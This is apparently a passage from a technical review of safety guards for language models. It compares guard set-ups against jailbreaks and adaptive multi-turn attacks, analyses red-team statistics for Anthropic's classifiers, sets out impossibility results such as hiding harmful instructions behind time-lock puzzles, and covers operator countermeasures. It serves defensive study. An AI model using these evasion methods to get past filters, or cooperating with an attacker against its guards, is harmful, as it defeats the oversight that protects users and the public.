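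| Weights | The guard's score for any text, without limit | Open-weight guards |

Suppose a guard blocks everything that scores above 0.5, and two prompts score 0.98 and 0.61. The attacker gets the same answer for both unless the guard also returns the scores, which show that the second prompt nearly passed and is the one to keep revising. A streaming guard reveals more than a plain refusal, because the point where the response stops suggests which passage raised the score. A background review reveals nothing until the operator acts on it.

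An attacker who has a guard's weights can run any number of tests on a private computer, and the operator has no record of them. The weights of Llama Guard and WildGuard are public, so an operator who uses either model unchanged gives every attacker this access. Fine-tuning the guard on private data makes tests on the public copy less reliable, but attacks on one model often work on related ones.

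Evaluators should normally assume that attackers know the design, as Anthropic did when it described its architecture to the people it paid to attack the system. A result that holds only while the design is secret can fail after one leak. VALID's bound is unusual because it would hold even if the operator published both models.

### Thirteen guards against nine attacks

In their 2025 survey of guards, Wang and colleagues compared 13 set-ups against nine attack methods, with Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B as the guarded models. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Some attacks used the same prompts throughout, and some prepared prompts for the guarded model without considering the guard. Three methods refined their prompts during the attack, so each guard received different prompts.

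The table gives attack success rates for some of the set-ups on Llama 3. The output guards in this test check the response together with the prompt:

| Guard | 1,000 collected jailbreaks | 600 prepared multi-turn attacks | 100 adaptive multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 22.7% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 7.8% | 22.7% | 96% |
| Llama Guard, output | 6.1% | 22.3% | 96% |
| WildGuard, input | 0.4% | 15.0% | 96% |
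| GuardReasoner, input | 0.0% | 14.3% | 92% |
| GuardReasoner, output | 2.3% | 10.7% | 95% |
| Gradient Cuff | 1.6% | 11.8% | 64% |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard stopped nearly all the collected jailbreaks but almost none of the adaptive multi-turn attacks. The last column covers only 100 requests, so the differences between 91% and 96% may be due to chance. Gradient Cuff, which needs access to the guarded model's internals, did best in that column but still failed on 64 of the 100 requests. It also wrongly flagged 8.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, the highest rate of any guard on that set.

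The attack in the last column was much stronger even without a guard, so the columns differ in more than adaptation. Adaptive attacks with small budgets can fail. Two others, which used single prompts, succeeded only 3% and 1% of the time against GuardReasoner as an input guard. But a guard's success against old prompts did not predict its failure against the strongest attack.

The first column also shows why a low success rate may have little to do with the guard. The perplexity filter let through all 1,000 collected jailbreaks, yet only 7.8% succeeded, because Llama 3 refused the rest. Llama Guard as an input check let through 56%, and 6.2% succeeded. Reporting only the guarded result would credit both filters with the model's refusals.

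Wang and colleagues also combine security, delay, memory use and false alarms into one ranking. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, ranks first, although it let through 60% of the attacks on average. It is fast and uses little memory, and both count towards its rank. For an operator worried about rare but severe misuse, the success rate of the strongest attack matters more than the average.

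### How to read red-team counts

People usually test a guard harder than automated attacks do, but they find few successful attacks, so the results are noisy. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities in four versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. If every attempt has the same small chance of success and attempts are independent, the number of finds follows a Poisson distribution. For $k$ finds, the exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from

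$$\mu_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2k} \quad \text{to} \quad \mu_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2k+2}$$

where $\chi^2_{q,\,d}$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. For 13 finds the limits are 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing by the number of attempts gives a rate:

| System | Finds | Attempts | Finds per million attempts | 95% interval |
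|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals all overlap, and a true rate of 15 per million would fit every system. The counts alone therefore don't rank the four.

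Comparing the oldest and newest systems directly is a better test than checking whether their intervals overlap. The newest had one of their 14 combined finds and received 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally robust, the newest would have at most one of the 14 finds about 15% of the time. Pooling the three later systems gives somewhat stronger evidence of progress. They had eight finds in 993,000 attempts, and if they were as robust as the oldest system, the oldest would have 13 or more of the 21 finds only 4.5% of the time. But this grouping was chosen after the results were known, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

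The final test found no universal jailbreak, but that is limited evidence that the system has none. Four attacks on the oldest system worked on all eight questions, or about 5.8 per million attempts. At that rate, a test of 198,000 attempts would find none 32% of the time. Attackers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme found one.

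Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because attempts aren't independent. One person may spend thousands of attempts refining a single idea, and several successful attacks may exploit the same weakness.

Anthropic also changed the test conditions. It raised the top reward, replaced half the questions, reduced the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and stopped deducting attempts from participants' credits. The last change may have encouraged more casual attempts, which would lower the number of working attacks found per attempt even if the guard had not improved.

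The number of attempts also depends on the guard. Cunningham and colleagues counted only participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter guard would push more people above that limit and increase the count.

Discovery times are also hard to compare between systems with different numbers of finds. The final system's only find took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note is the longest time to a first find among the four systems. The fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the guards are equally strong.

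Anthropic would need about 2.5 million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 18.7 per million to half that rate, at the usual 5% significance level. All four tests together had 1.7 million attempts. An evaluator with a smaller budget can learn more by examining how each successful attack worked than by comparing totals.

### The assumption behind each score

Attackers succeed when they find text for which a guard's score no longer tracks harm. Each kind of score relies on a different assumption:

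| Score | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of the prompt | Attacks are less probable than ordinary text. |
| Backtranslation | The response reveals the request, and the guarded model refuses a plain version of it. |
| Probability of a verdict token | New attacks resemble the labelled training examples. |
| Class-conditional likelihood | The model of unsafe text covers what attackers write. |
| Ratio to a domain model | Harmful text is off topic. |
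| Forecast from the first tokens | The opening of a response predicts the rest. |
| Linear probe | Harmful exchanges produce activations like those in the training data. |

By 2025, fluent attacks had broken the assumption that attacks look unlikely to a language model. The assumptions behind trained guards are harder to break, and developers can partly repair them by training on new examples. But these guards still depend on a sample of unsafe text, and attackers can write unsafe text that differs from it.

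A class-conditional guard is especially unreliable on text that resembles neither class, because both likelihoods are low and the difference between them may be mostly estimation error. Suppose the estimated log-likelihoods are −897 under "unsafe" and −900 under "safe", each with a standard error of 5. The difference of 3 has a standard error of about 7, so it is weak evidence about which label fits better. A guard could flag text for a closer check when both likelihoods are unusually low, but it would then also flag text in rare languages or on unusual subjects.

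Guards that classify text by meaning need to interpret it about as well as the guarded model does, but they are usually smaller to save computation. One of the main theoretical results about filtering starts from this gap in ability.

### What theory rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, prove a limit on guards that judge an output by its meaning. They assume the guarded model can apply any reversible transformation to its answer if the user asks, and that the user may know how to reverse it. They also require the guard to treat a transformed text as harmful if the recipient can recover harmful content from it.

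For any output the guard permits, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into that output. The user may know how to reverse the transformation, so the guard should have blocked the output. A consistent guard therefore has to block everything, unless its policy forbids nothing.

The proof relies on knowledge a user might have, however unlikely that is. "Good morning" could be a code for anything, but it almost never is. Using a guard that works with probabilities means accepting this small risk, and the theorem sets no minimum for the guard's error rate. The strict result also doesn't apply to exchange classifiers because, as Glukhov and colleagues note, it doesn't cover guards that use the input as well as the output.

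They also apply Rice's theorem to guards that have to judge programs. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a permitted set, unless the set includes all behaviours or none. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers because their memory is limited, but in practice virus detection faces the same difficulty, especially when a program's author is trying to evade it.

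A guard that processes each conversation alone can't stop a user from obtaining harmless pieces in separate conversations and combining them into something harmful, even if it judges every exchange correctly. But the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, so this attack is less worrying from novices than from experts. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a computer-security problem and add access controls and user monitoring.

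Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the gap in computing power between guard and model. Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve. The standard example is

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Someone who knows them can first reduce the exponent. If $t$ is a billion and $n$ has 2,048 bits, the shortcut replaces a billion squarings with a few thousand operations.

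Ball and colleagues prove that, for some possible models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. An attacker hides the harmful instruction behind a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt.

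The attack also assumes a model that looks for the puzzle, solves it and follows the hidden instruction. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts. If the model actively cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, the filter fails even when it has much more computing time than the model.

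The theorem on output filters also covers filters that process the prompt and can run for longer than the model. It applies when nobody can easily tell from an answer whether it will cause harm. The paper's examples include a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise, as in an explicit request for stolen passwords.

Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no low-compute external filter works for every possible model, which is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside the model can't make it safe. The theorems don't show that current models behave like the ones constructed for the proofs, or how often a guard must fail on ordinary attacks. They also don't rule out guards that use the model's internals. A linear probe uses the results of computation that a small external guard couldn't perform,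 so it might detect an instruction after the model has decoded it. No theorem guarantees this, and a developer who built a malicious model could try to make its activations misleading too.

### What operators can do in response

Operators can make adaptation take more time and effort even if the guard is imperfect. The simplest measure is to hide the guard's scores and return only a stock refusal. Operators don't have to hide the guard itself, so legitimate users still know when to rephrase a request. Cunningham and colleagues don't test how much hiding the scores slows attackers down, and it makes no difference if the attacker has the guard's weights.

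Closing accounts limits how many attempts an attacker can make. Suppose an attacker needs 198,000 attempts, the guard blocks half of them, and the operator closes an account after 50 blocks. The attacker would use up 1,980 accounts. With a refusal rate of 0.05%, an average user would reach 50 blocks only after 100,000 requests, although someone who works on a sensitive subject could get there much sooner. Participants in a bounty programme can continue after a block, so their results don't reflect this protection. Bans are less useful against attackers who prepare their attacks elsewhere or use stolen accounts.

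GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, lists five current safeguard practices: monitoring, access control, filtering the pre-training data, safety methods after pre-training, and evaluations before release. Filtering the pre-training data has an advantage against adaptive attackers, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired.

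A second guard helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two guards that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their errors were independent, but still 5% if they missed the same attacks. Anthropic's probe and text classifier seem to make different mistakes, but Cunningham and colleagues measured this on attacks that people had already made. An attacker who can query the combined system searches for prompts that fool both guards, so errors that were nearly independent on old attacks may not be on new ones.

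Bounties let the operator learn about weaknesses before criminals use them, but they reduce risk only if the operator fixes them. Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions and grading criteria made the attackers' reports more useful. The experts who broke the cascade did so outside the programme, which shows that a bounty's results depend on who takes part.

The speed of these fixes matters as much as the number of finds. If new attacks appear at random at a rate of $a$ per day and each stays usable for $d$ days, the chance that at least one is usable at a given moment is

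$$1 - e^{-ad}$$

If new attacks appear at random, one every 30 days on average, the chance that at least one is unfixed at any given time is 63% if a fix takes 30 days and 9.5% if it takes three. The fix time is counted from when an attacker finds the weakness, not when the operator learns of it, so retraining quickly helps little without good monitoring. The operator also has to check the threshold again after retraining.

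Some attacks make the guarded model less capable, which indirectly protects the operator. Two attacks did this when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond. The accuracy figures understate the damage because guessing among the four options would score 25%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, its scores imply that it knew about 66% of the answers without an attack, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the other.

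Disguising a request to get it past a guard can make the model's answers worse. This matters most in long tasks, where one wrong step can ruin the result. A guard that forces attackers to use such disguises can therefore be useful even when they get past it. But a stronger model may remain dangerous after losing some of its ability. Evaluators should measure the quality of the answers an attack obtains as well as whether it gets through.

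### Anthropic's release pause

An operator can also delay a model until its guards improve. Anthropic's chief executive announced on November 30, 2026 that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his explanation that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

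This release pause is separate from a six-week training delay, though Johnson's article treats them as one decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the six-week delay applies to Anthropic's next model and is meant to improve security and alignment. The release pause has no fixed length and depends on the classifiers.

Anthropic has published some of the most extensive tests of any guard, yet it still found its classifiers inadequate for stronger models. The pause gives the company time to attack the classifiers before the public can. To show with 95% confidence that attackers find fewer than five vulnerabilities per million attempts, Anthropic would need about 600,000 attempts that find none, three times as many as in its test of the final system.
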